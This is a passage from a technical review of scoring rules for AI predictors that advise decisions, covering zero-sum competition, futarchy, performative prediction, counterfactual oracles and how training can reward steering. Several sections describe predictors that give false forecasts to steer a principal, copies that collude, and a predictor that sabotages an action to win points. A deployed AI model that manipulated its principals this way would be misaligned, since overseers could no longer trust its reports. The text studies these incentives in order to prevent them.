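The *mean-max rule* averages the forecasts for each action and takes the action with the best average. Hudson proves that if there are exactly two predictors and the principal's preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*, this rule also selects the best action in every equilibrium, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Under this axiom, a principal that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies the axiom.

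When the principal averages two predictors' reports, either predictor can outweigh the other. If the second predictor reports 0 for A and 0.25 for B, the first can report 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The averages are then 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B, so the principal takes A and the first predictor gains 0.25 points. Its false forecast for B loses it no points because the principal doesn't take B.

With three predictors, one may not be able to change the principal's choice alone. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, but all three predictors report 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. Even if one of them switches to reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.4 for A and 0.53 for B, and the principal still takes B. No single predictor can gain by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium in which the principal takes the worse action.

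Two of the three could break it together. If both report 0.9 for A and 0 for B, the principal takes A, and each of them gains 0.32 points from the third. Hudson shows that the mean-max rule works for any number of predictors if the definition of equilibrium also excludes reports that a group could gain by changing together. If the principal can't count on predictors to form such groups, it can believe one predictor at random and take the action that this predictor rates highest. This also leads to the best action in every equilibrium.

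### Why the score has to be zero-sum

Hudson also proves a converse. If a symmetric score, together with some decision rule, always produces the best choice of action and honest forecasts for that action, the score must be zero-sum. The published version allows one addition, a payment that depends only on the rivals' reports. This payment doesn't affect a predictor's incentives because the predictor can't influence it. In practice the principal may well need such a payment, for example a fixed fee, because experts who expect to earn zero have little reason to take part.

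Hudson's theorem is consistent with the remedies from earlier sections. Othman and Sandholm's score for a single predictor isn't symmetric. Inverse-probability weighting is symmetric, but it needs random choice, and the theorem is about deterministic decision rules.

Symmetry matters to Hudson because a symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without working out how much each outcome is worth. Hudson concludes from the theorem that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when people train predictive models. Anyone who wants such incentives without choosing at random or rewarding outcomes has to deliberately build in competition between predictors.

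### Searching through many actions

So far, each action has had one fixed probability of success, which assumes that the principal describes its actions in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what they would order there. The forecast can then influence the order. If the forecast is that the diner won't enjoy the meal, they may order something cheap, which may make the forecast come true. Listing each dish as a separate action leaves less room for this, but the list can get too long to compare item by item.

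The principal can shorten the work by splitting the list in half and asking what will happen if it continues with each half. It keeps the half with the better forecast and splits again until one action is left. A list of a million actions takes about 20 rounds. The diner could similarly choose a cuisine first, then a restaurant and then a dish.

A forecast for half of the list depends on what the principal will do later, which the predictors can work out backward from the last round. In that round the principal compares two single actions and, by the main theorem, takes the better one. In the round before, the forecast for each pair is therefore the forecast for its better action. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so each half is worth exactly as much as its best action. The principal has to leave out any payment that depends on the rivals' reports, because a predictor's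 report in one round can influence what its rivals report in the next.

With a powerful enough predictor, the principal needs only one comparison. It first asks a predictor which action the principal will take, and rewards that prediction for accuracy in the ordinary way. It then compares the predicted action with the set of all the others. Since an honest comparison selects the best action, the first predictor can only be right by naming that action. This saves the principal effort, but the predictor now has to find the best of a million actions.

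### Experiments with a small neural network

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and chose an action by *softmax*, which favors actions with higher expected utility but gives every action some chance.

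The predictor was another neural network, which Hudson trained with the log score. Training of this kind changes a network in small steps, each in the direction that improves its score fastest (the *gradient*). Usually the calculation treats the principal's choice as given. Hudson let it include the effect of the forecast on the choice, so that the network could also improve its score by making a predictable action more likely. This builds the temptation to steer directly into training. (Hudson also discusses how steering might arise without it.)

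The first experiment compared ordinary training under this temptation with two zero-sum versions. In the *exact* version, the network competed with a copy of itself that made identical forecasts, and the calculation treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The other version used *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network. Two random selections gave slightly different forecasts, and Hudson trained each against the other.

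Hudson tracked forecast accuracy for the actions the principal chose, average accuracy over all eight actions, and the principal's utility. The network without a rival became the most accurate about the chosen actions. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the principal's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy over all actions kept rising, and so did the principal's utility. The published version of the paper reports that both zero-sum versions differ significantly from ordinary training on these measures.

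According to Hudson, steering by a network without a rival gets worse as training continues. The less accurate the network's forecasts about an action are, the more the network gains by steering the principal away from that action. It also has less incentive to correct a mistaken forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to choose the action.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer and tried to train this out of it. Besides the two zero-sum versions, Hudson tried simply removing the effect of the forecast on the choice from the gradient, which is like training on historical data. The exact version performed about the same as this simpler fix, and it is easy to see why. If $\pi_a$ is the probability of action $a$ and $g_a$ is the copy's forecast, the network maximizes

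$$\sum_a \pi_a\left[\bar S(f_a,p_a)-\bar S(g_a,p_a)\right].$$

When the two forecasts are identical, every bracket is zero, so shifting probability from one action to another does not change the network's score. The network can improve its score only by becoming more accurate, as it would if the calculation ignored the choice of action.

The dropout version reduced steering faster than the simpler fix and ended with higher accuracy and higher utility for the principal. These differences were statistically significant, but those between the dropout and exact versions were not. In the preprint, Hudson guesses that the dropout version did better because the principal tried a wider range of actions. In the published version, the guess is that when the two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one benefits if the principal chooses that action, which helps training escape from a bad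 state. Neither paper tests these explanations.

Hudson reports no major changes after replacing the log score with the Brier score, averaging the forecasts, using more than two predictors, training on historical data first, or letting the principal choose only among actions with above-median expected utility. The last check matters because softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen, whereas the main theorem is about a principal that always takes the action that looks best. None of the tests uses real data or a principal with preferences more complicated than expected utility. The tests show that gradient training can follow the incentives the theory describes, at least in a small network where the experimenter supplied those incentives directly.

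### Predictors who know different things

The proof needs predictors who all know the same things. Suppose both predictors know that A has a 0.5 chance of success, but B's chance is 0.4 and only the first predictor knows it. The second believes that it is 0.1. If both are honest, the principal takes A and both score zero. If the first predictor instead reports 0.51 for B, the principal takes B, and the first predictor expects to gain

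$$(0.4-0.1)^2-(0.4-0.51)^2 = 0.09-0.0121 \approx 0.078.$$

This is the decision-market manipulation again, with the rival's mistaken belief in place of the old price.

The principal can also choose badly when both predictors are honest, because the optimistic-max rule tends to select whichever action a predictor has overestimated. If the second predictor sincerely believes that B has a 0.6 chance when the true chance is 0.25, the rule selects B. The first predictor tells the truth about B, gains 0.1225 points, and has no reason to prevent the bad decision.

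Private information causes a further difficulty, even when everyone's beliefs are reasonable. If the principal takes B, this suggests that some rival had good news about B. A predictor's forecast for B is scored only if the principal takes B, so its best forecast is what it would believe after learning of that choice, which may be higher than what it believes now.

The score also encourages predictors to seek private information, because a predictor can earn more than zero only by knowing something a rival doesn't. Hudson hoped to extend the theorem to private information but could not, and now thinks such a result is unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions.

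Hudson regards this as less urgent if the rivals are two versions of the same model, since they have the same information. Using two versions also avoids training a second model. In the experiments, dropout made their forecasts differ slightly, but this did not lead to dishonesty. However, these differences are random, so neither version is consistently better informed about a particular action. Two human experts, or two models trained on different data, can have lasting advantages that they learn to exploit.

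Copies of one model also share their mistakes. If the model wrongly believes that B is better than A, both copies will honestly report that belief, and neither will earn anything by correcting the other.

### Copies that coordinate

In the A/B example, two predictors who both report 0.2 for A each score zero, the same as two honest ones. Telling the truth gains 0.09 only if the other keeps lying. If the predictors are copies, each might expect the other, facing the same question, to give the same report. It would then expect to score zero whatever it reported, so the score would give it no reason to stop lying. Hudson's exact training method rules this out by treating the copy's forecasts as fixed when it calculates the gradient, but the finished model may not treat its copies' forecasts as fixed.

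Collusion can't raise the predictors' total score, which is always zero, but it lets them serve an outside interest while losing fewer points. Suppose both predictors own shares in the company that benefits from B. A predictor acting alone against an honest rival has to report just over 0.5 for B, and loses 0.0625 points by doing so. If the two agree to understate A, they get the same decision without losing any points. Each could still gain 0.09 points by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if their outside interest is worth more than that, or if they expect to meet again and can retaliate. The zero-sum score removes only the interest in the decision that the accuracy score creates.

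### Compared with paying for outcomes

A principal with two predictors can use a simpler method. It asks the first to recommend an action and rewards it in proportion to the utility of the outcome. It then asks the second to forecast the outcome of the recommended action and rewards it by the Brier score. The first predictor has an incentive to recommend the best action, and the second has no incentive to lie because it can't affect the recommendation. The principal therefore gets the action the first predictor judges best and an honest forecast of its outcome, which is most of what the zero-sum score provides. The method also works when the predictors have different information.

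Hudson objects to outcome payments because they require the principal to specify its utility function. They can also fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or its ability to report what it wants. Under the zero-sum score, the principal instead picks the action whose forecast it likes best.

This advantage is smaller than it seems. A principal that chooses between forecasts has to compare whole probability distributions in advance, including many outcomes that will never happen, whereas one that pays for outcomes only has to value the outcome that occurs, after it occurs. The comparison is easy when each forecast is a single probability of success. But Hudson acknowledges that people already have trouble with distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes with slightly fewer. Hudson proposes having two debaters take turns grouping similar outcomes together, until splitting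 the groups further would no longer change the principal's mind.

The zero-sum score has a clearer advantage for principals who don't maximize expected utility. For example, the official who would rather toss a coin between two deserving towns couldn't build this preference into a payment to a single expert. With the optimistic-max rule, the official only needs a consistent ranking of the forecasts, which can put the coin toss first.

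### Predictors that can change the outcome

When Hudson presented these results on an online forum, a reader asked whether competing predictors might benefit from making the world harder to predict. Hudson replied that this would hurt them all equally, and making it easier to predict would help them all equally, so the effects cancel out. This is exactly true for predictors that make the same forecast, because they get the same score whatever happens.

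The same reader then asked about predictors that can affect the outcome by other means than their forecasts. Suppose two predictors know that A has a 0.5 chance of success, and one of them is able to sabotage it. That predictor reports 0.01 for A while its rival honestly reports 0.5. The principal still takes A, because it goes by the more favorable forecast. The saboteur then makes sure that A fails, and wins by

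$$0.5^2-0.01^2 \approx 0.25.$$

Hudson agreed that predictors with such powers would have a reason to use them, but replied that, by default, a predictive model can only make predictions. This reply applies to a program that only outputs probabilities, but not to an engineer who forecasts whether a project will succeed and then works on it.

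## What a prediction about an untaken action refers to

The earlier sections mostly gave each action one fixed chance of success, and a forecast was correct if it matched that chance. But "the chance that this action succeeds" can mean several things. Suppose an operation succeeds for 90% of patients in good condition and 10% of those in bad condition, and the two groups are the same size. The surgeon can tell the groups apart and operates only on patients in good condition. The predictor doesn't know who is in which group and has to give one forecast for all patients.

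| Prediction | Question | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | How often does the operation succeed when the surgeon chooses to operate? | 90% |
| Interventional | How often would it succeed if the surgeon had to operate on everyone? | 50% |
| Case-specific counterfactual | Would it have succeeded for this patient, whom the surgeon turned away? | 10% |

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) associates these questions with seeing, doing and imagining. For a driver, "will I avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a question about doing, and "was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is a question about imagining.

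A predictor scored on the operations that take place does best by forecasting 90%. This forecast is honest and accurate, but it could mislead a hospital that is choosing between the operation and a drug that works for 70% of patients in either condition. If the hospital operated on everyone because of the 90% forecast, its success rate would fall to 50%. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. The patient's condition affects both the choice of action and the outcome, so the action and the outcome are correlated for reasons other than the effect of the operation.

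If the surgeon can describe the patient's condition in words, the hospital can ask for a separate forecast for each condition. It then learns to operate on patients in good condition and give the others the drug. But the surgeon's judgment may rest on impressions that the surgeon never records, in which case any list of conditions given to the predictor will be incomplete.

### Why random choice removes the difference

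If the surgeon tosses a coin for each patient, the patients who have the operation are in good condition as often as patients in general. The operation then succeeds in

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=50\%$$

of the cases where it takes place, and the conditional and interventional predictions agree. The coin has to be independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

Adding a little randomness to the surgeon's own choices is not enough. Suppose the surgeon tosses a coin for a tenth of the patients and uses judgment for the rest. Patients in good condition now have the operation 95% of the time and the others 5% of the time. Among the patients who have it, the success rate is

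$$\frac{0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1}{0.95+0.05}=86\%.$$

The hospital can move the best forecast from 86% to 50% in two ways. It can score the predictor only on the patients for whom the surgeon tossed a coin, or it can use inverse-probability weighting, which divides each score by that patient's own chance of being operated on, 0.95 or 0.05. Dividing by the average chance of 0.5 would leave the best forecast at 86%.

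Random choice can also reveal the 10% in the table. If the surgeon first writes down which patients they would turn away, and a coin flip then determines who gets the operation, the hospital can see how the operation goes for patients the surgeon would have turned away. Bareinboim and colleagues use this kind of randomization to learn policies that take the agent's first intention into account.

Some questions about a single case still can't be answered. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug, half recover without it, and the rest die. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A randomized trial would give the same result in both cases. But if an untreated patient has died, the first theory implies that the drug would have made no difference, and the second implies that it would have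 saved them. No score based on observed outcomes can favor either answer. A principal choosing a treatment for the next patient doesn't need to know which is right, since that patient's chance of recovery is 50% with or without the drug, under both theories. The answer matters more to a court deciding whether a doctor's choice caused a death.

### Correlation or cause in decision markets

A long dispute about decision markets centers on the difference between conditional and interventional predictions. Robin Hanson calls the use of these markets in government *futarchy*. The market for an untaken action is void, so traders bet only on what happens in cases where the principal takes the action.

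Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices therefore reflect correlations. For example, suppose replacing a company's chief executive would slightly raise its share price, but there are rumors that the chair of the board hates the executive enough to wreck the company. Firing the executive would suggest that the rumors are true, so the market for "fired" trades at a lower price than the market for "kept", even though the firing itself would help. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, makes the same point with an election. A fact about a foreign leader affects both who wins and whether there is a nuclear attack, so a candidate can look dangerous even if electing her has no effect on the risk.

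Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the prices make the decision does not avoid this. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. The principal flips the coin whose market has the higher price, and each share in that market pays a dollar for heads. If traders expect to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay nearly a dollar for a share in it. If B always lands heads, the share pays a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the principal flips A, and the traders get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But by the time the market closed, they had learned which kind of coin B was, and the prices were right.

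A reader of Dynomight's post argues that such distortions mainly affect actions that are unlikely to be chosen. Suppose tests have a 1% chance of showing that amputation is the best treatment for a patient's cancer. Traders can safely pay too much for shares in amputation while the price is low, because they will get a refund unless the tests support amputation. Once the price is high enough that the doctors might amputate even without the tests' support, the traders could lose their money and would want to sell.

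This defense fails if the decision may come at any moment. In a second version of the coin example, each day brings a 1/30 chance that the market settles without warning and a 1/30 chance that traders learn what kind of coin B is. The two events are equally likely to come first. If B is ahead when the market settles early, the principal flips it and it lands heads 59% of the time. If the news comes first, the principal flips B only if it always lands heads. The value of a share, given that the principal flips B, is

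$$\frac{0.5\times0.59+0.5\times0.59\times1}{0.5+0.5\times0.59}\approx0.74$$

dollars. B therefore trades above A right up to the decision, and would do so even if A had a 70% chance of heads. A principal who followed the prices could then flip a coin that is 11 percentage points worse.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He blames a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and the principal uses that information to decide. To avoid this, he says the principal should announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, and people who know what the principal knows should be allowed to trade. If the right time is uncertain, each day's market can offer waiting as a third option, so that the price of "flip B now" no longer includes the benefit of later news.

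*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that the market can produce the same sequence by itself. Its example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but traders may expect the market to approve it only if the economy is strong. Each trader then values "approve" highly because approval would mean that other traders have good news about the economy.

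How much this matters depends on what traders know at the close. Suppose welfare will be 100 in a strong economy and 80 in a weak one, and the bull lowers welfare by one point. While traders are unsure about the economy, "approve" may trade near 99 and "reject" near 80. If they all learn before the close that the economy is strong, "reject" is worth 100 and the bull should lose. That information removes the confounding, but if everyone is sure that "approve" will win, the "reject" market is certain to be void and nobody gains by correcting its price.

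Random choice can deal with both problems if the bets settle only when the choice is random. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes a scheme in which the principal cancels all bets 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes a random action and pays the winners. (EDT is *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what taking it would be evidence for.) The prices should then be interventional predictions, which the principal can use to choose actions in the other 99.9% of cases. To attract traders who are paid so rarely, a principal who would normally spend \$10,000 on a subsidy has to offer \$10 million, though an insurer might cover this for slightly more than \$10,000. The factor of 1,000 serves the same purpose as the weights in inverse-probability weighting.

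Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a version in which the principal randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would have accepted, so it never has to adopt a proposal it thinks is bad. But a reader points out that the market for rejection would then have to pay only on the random rejections. Otherwise, most of the proposals it paid on would still be ones the principal had a reason to reject.

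*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that prices stop being causal as soon as anyone acts on them, even under a scheme like the 99.9% one. This doesn't follow, because what the principal does in the cancelled cases has no effect on what the bets pay. The post's argument about manipulation is better. Suppose a contractor gets a government contract 80% of the time if its price is highest, and the market settles in 1% of cases, half of them on the contractor's side. The contractor could risk losing about 160 times the value of the contract and still profit on average. Larger subsidies would attract traders to bet against the contractor, but those traders would need enough capital to match its bets and would rarely be paid.

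### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when the action is chosen at random, an interventional prediction has a single correct value only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone. Researchers call a forecast that changes what it describes a *performative prediction*.

In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster gives the chance of a large number of Covid-19 cases, and the authorities impose social distancing if this chance is above 1/2. The number of cases is always low with distancing and always high without it. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

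A conditional forecast solves the problem. The forecaster can say that there will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it. The authorities then impose distancing, the number of cases stays low, and the forecast is correct. This works because of forecast invariance, which means that once the authorities have decided, the number of cases no longer depends on the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues show that, if all we know is which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action and nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome. The surgeon's example violates the second condition. Suppose the surgeon operates on everyone if the forecast is above 70%, and only on patients in good condition if it is lower. The success rate among operated patients is then 50% after a high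 forecast and 90% after a low one, so no conditional forecast is correct.

### Fixed points and the reward for missing them

If the outcome's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is always correct. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, a number that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is $f$, the chance of a run becomes

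$$q(f)=f-\tfrac32(f-0.1)(f-0.6)(f-0.9),$$

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the Brier score that the forecaster can expect at each of them and at the two extremes.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, since announcing it makes the chance of a run about 95%. It is also very harmful, because a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe. The inaccurate forecast scores better because the unavoidable part of the Brier score is smaller for more predictable events. The forecaster reduces that part by changing the event, whereas the predictor reduced it earlier by changing the action.

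The general formula for proper scores shows how large the error can be. With the convex function $G$, a forecaster expects $G(f)+G'(f)\,(q(f)-f)$. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression must be zero there, so

$$f-q(f)=q'(f)\,\frac{G'(f)}{G''(f)}.$$

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, $q'(f)$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the event, and the fraction depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the right side is $q'(f)\,(f-\tfrac12)$, so the forecaster exaggerates away from 1/2, and exaggerates more when its forecast has more influence.

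Suppose the actual chance rises by 0.3 points for each point of the forecast, and the two are equal only at 70%. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of $-0.21$. The highest-scoring forecast is 85%, which scores $-0.201$ even though it raises the actual chance only to 74.5%. Under the Brier score, the gap between the highest-scoring forecast and the actual chance can never exceed half of the largest slope of $q$, the function that gives the actual chance for each forecast. In simulations with linear influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach this bound for slopes up to 0.5.

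No strictly proper score avoids the problem altogether. For each one, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if the function $q$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

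With two outcomes, the principal can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a score for which $G'/G''$ is small. The function $G(f)=e^{Kf}$ makes this ratio $1/K$. If the slope is at most 0.3, $K=30$ keeps the error below about 0.01. But the penalty for a given misreport is then about 160,000 times as large for an event with a 90% chance as for one with a 50% chance, so a learning program would put nearly all its effort into the more likely event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that guarantees such a small error has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

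A forecaster restricted to fixed points may still prefer a bad one. The exponential score rewards an honest forecaster more for higher probabilities, so the newspaper's forecaster would choose the fixed point near 90%. The mirrored function $e^{-Kf}$ would favor the one near 10%, but the principal has to know in advance whether high or low probabilities are better.

The preference disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome's probability as given, adjusts its forecast to match, and repeats this after people have reacted. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Neither is trying to cause or prevent a run, but the starting forecast still determines how likely a run is. The next section considers whether trained models behave like this or learn to exploit their influence.

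Boeken and colleagues' method of subtracting the reward for predictability also works for performative predictions, as long as a correct forecast exists. The expected loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the chance of the event once the forecast is made, so it is zero at every fixed point. The principal still needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which would be hard to get for runs on the same bank.

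### Actions described too coarsely

Asking about actions restores forecast invariance only if the description of the action includes everything the forecast can influence. "Invest in solar" leaves out who will run the project. Suppose managers assign better engineers to projects with good forecasts, so that a forecast of $f$ makes the chance of a profit $0.4+0.3f$. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance is about 57%. A predictor rewarded by the Brier score does best with a forecast of 62.5%, which makes the actual chance just under 59%.

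Inverse-probability weighting doesn't correct this. The weights cancel the probability of choosing solar, but the forecast still affects the chance of success after the company has chosen. The company could ask about "invest in solar with this team and this budget" and commit itself to both. Each detail it commits to removes one way the forecast can affect success, but makes the list of actions longer.

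A more detailed description also can't determine what other people do. If customers read a forecast of failure and stay away, the forecast affects profit through choices the company doesn't control. The company can try to keep the forecast secret, but the managers who use it will still know it.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a more drastic way to remove the predictor's influence, the *counterfactual oracle*. An *oracle* here is an AI system that only answers questions. After the oracle writes an answer, a random device sometimes erases it before anyone can read it, and the principal later scores the erased answer against what happened. If someone reads the answer, the oracle gets the same score whatever the outcome.

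The oracle writes its answer before it knows whether anyone will read it, but the answer affects its score only if nobody does. An unread answer can't influence the event, so an ordinary proper score again gives the oracle a reason to be honest. Erasure can be rare, because lowering its rate weakens this incentive without reversing it. The principal must do without the answer whenever the device erases it.

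In the epidemic example, the oracle would predict many cases, because the authorities would not impose distancing without a warning. If they read the prediction and do impose distancing, few people fall ill. The prediction was still correct about what would have happened if nobody had read it.

This shows the authorities what will happen if they carry on without advice, but not whether distancing works. They could ask the oracle for a forecast for each action, but then the earlier problems return. If they never impose distancing after an erasure, the oracle's forecast for distancing is never scored. If they impose it only when hospitals are already filling up, the forecast is confounded.

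They could fix this by choosing the action at random after each erasure and weighting the scores. Erasure removes the forecast's influence, and the random choice removes the confounding. This gives an interventional prediction of what would happen under each action if nobody had read the forecast. The outcome may still differ once people read the forecast if they react to it directly, for instance by staying at home before any order.

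### Actions with no chance of being taken

Without random choice, the principal may be certain not to take some action. A conditional prediction for that action then has no definite value. The usual definition is

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{action})=\frac{P(\text{action and success})}{P(\text{action})},$$

and if the action has zero probability, this is zero divided by zero. Any number is consistent with the rest of the predictor's beliefs.

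Boeken and colleagues avoid the division by starting from a causal model, which specifies what the outcome would be for each action whether or not anyone takes it. An engineer can similarly calculate how a bridge would respond to a load it will never carry. This gives the forecast a meaning, but the principal still can't check it by observing the action.

The difficulty is more serious for a program that reasons about its own choices. In the *5-and-10 problem*, a program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and looks for a proof of what it would receive for each choice. Once it finds such a proof, it takes the bill with the higher proven value. It should obviously take the ten, but suppose it finds a proof of this statement:

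*If I take the five, I get \$5, and if I take the ten, I get \$0.*

The program then takes the five and gets \$5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The whole statement is therefore true even though taking the ten would have earned \$10. Such statements are called *spurious counterfactuals*.

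Löb's theorem, a result in logic, can supply such a proof. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The program can work out from its own code that if the statement above were provable, it would find the proof, take the five and make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. If the program finds this proof before a better one, it takes the five.

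Probabilities alone don't prevent this. A program that is certain it will take the five can assign any expected value to the ten. If it assigns \$0, it has a reason to take the five. The false prediction is then never tested, just as a predictor's low report for the better action is never tested under the max rule. In the 5-and-10 problem, however, the false prediction can arise even if nobody gains from it.

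*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen) describes how a program could learn such predictions from experience. A *Garrabrant inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. The traders are simple programs that bet on the statements, and those that bet well gain money, which gives them more influence on later prices.

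Benson-Tilsen considers a series of agents that each make one choice. The procedure for the latest agent is as follows.

1. It works out which actions the earlier agents took, by recomputing their choices.
2. It gives each trader's past bets credit according to what the trader predicted for the action that was actually taken.
3. For each action now available, it tells the traders to suppose that the agent takes it, and runs the market to get a probability for every possible world.
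4. It calculates the expected utility of each action from these probabilities, and takes the action with the highest.

The traders receive the action as an input, and the program never divides by the action's probability, so even an action the program has no chance of taking gets a definite prediction. The market gives the most weight to traders whose predictions about earlier actions were accurate. If the agents have taken different actions in similar situations, the market can therefore learn what each action leads to.

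But the traders gain and lose money only on actions that the agents take. Suppose every agent chooses between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill, and the richest traders correctly predict \$5 for taking the first but wrongly predict \$0 for taking the second. Every agent then takes the \$5 bill, so these traders never lose money on their false prediction. A single agent that took the \$10 bill would expose the mistake, but no agent has a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a natural baseline.

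## When training passes the score's incentives to a learning system

The theorems in the earlier sections describe a predictor that maximizes its expected score. Training may or may not push a model to do this. Whether a scoring rule rewards a model for steering can depend on the training method.

### Two gradients for the same score

Suppose a model forecasts $f_A$ and $f_B$ for two actions whose true chances of success are $p_A$ and $p_B$. The principal chooses by softmax, so it takes A with probability

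$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(f_A-f_B)}}$$

and B otherwise. A larger $k$ makes it follow the forecasts more closely. If the principal applies the unweighted Brier score to the forecast for the action taken, the model's expected score is

$$J = \pi\,\bar S_A + (1-\pi)\,\bar S_B, \qquad \bar S_a = -(p_a-f_a)^2 - p_a(1-p_a).$$

One training method fits the model to records of past decisions. Each record contains the action that the principal took and its outcome, and training adjusts the forecast for that action. The choice is part of the data, so the calculation holds $\pi$ fixed. On average, training pushes the two forecasts by

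$$2\pi(p_A-f_A) \quad\text{and}\quad 2(1-\pi)(p_B-f_B).$$

Both pushes are zero when the forecasts are honest.

The other method is reinforcement learning on realized scores. The model reports, the principal chooses in response, and the model's score for that round becomes its reward. Now $\pi$ changes with the forecasts, which adds a second term to each push:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_A} = 2\pi(p_A-f_A) + \underbrace{k\pi(1-\pi)(\bar S_A-\bar S_B)}_{\text{steering}},$$

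$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_B} = 2(1-\pi)(p_B-f_B) - \underbrace{k\pi(1-\pi)(\bar S_A-\bar S_B)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The steering term raises the forecast for whichever action has the higher expected score and lowers the forecast for the other, regardless of which action is better for the principal.

In the A/B example, where the chances are 0.5 and 0.25, the principal chooses A 92% of the time if the model is honest and $k=10$. Training the model to fit records doesn't change these forecasts, but reinforcement learning pushes the forecast for A down and the forecast for B up, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.044. If training follows this gradient until it converges, the forecast for A falls to zero and the forecast for B settles near 0.31. The principal then chooses A only 4% of the time, and the model's expected score rises from $-0.245$ to $-0.204$.

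A program can learn to respond to the steering term without knowing how the principal decides. In a *policy-gradient* method, the program varies its reports at random and makes the ones that earned high scores more likely. Training therefore reinforces low reports for A if high scores tend to follow them, whatever the reason for those scores.

Training a model to fit records does not reward it for steering the principal's choice, even if its own advice produced the records, as long as each update treats the choice as given. But this training is slow to correct forecasts for rarely taken actions. In the example, the forecast for B gets only 8% of the correction it would get if the principal always took B, and the forecast for an action missing from the records gets none. The model can therefore keep a false forecast that happens to lead the principal to avoid the action that would test it.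 The records can also be confounded, as with the surgeon who operated only on patients in good condition.

Inverse-probability weighting fixes the reinforcement learning version. When the principal divides each realized score by the probability of the chosen action, the two pushes become $2(p_A-f_A)$ and $2(p_B-f_B)$. This removes the steering term and gives rare actions the same average push as common ones, although the individual updates are much noisier.

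### How steering could return

Hudson deliberately included the steering term in the toy experiments, and lists four ways a model might come to steer even if nobody includes the term on purpose.

1. The model might search through possible predictions and output the one with the highest expected score. A developer could build this search in, or the model could learn it.
2. Something other than gradient training might select for steering, such as competition between firms or a procedure that trains many models and keeps the most successful.
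3. A model trained only on historical data might be deployed where it knows that its forecasts have influence. On historical data, reporting one's beliefs and reporting whatever scores best lead to the same forecasts, so training can't favor one habit over the other.
4. Developers might produce powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradients at all.

Hudson does not test these possibilities. The second requires the least of the model. Suppose a company fits ten models to its records, and one of them mistakenly reports 0.2 for A. The company tries each model as an adviser under the max rule and keeps the one with the best average Brier score. As before, leading the company to B gets a better score than accurate advice would, so the company keeps the mistaken model even though no model was trying to steer its choice.

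### Learning agents in a decision market

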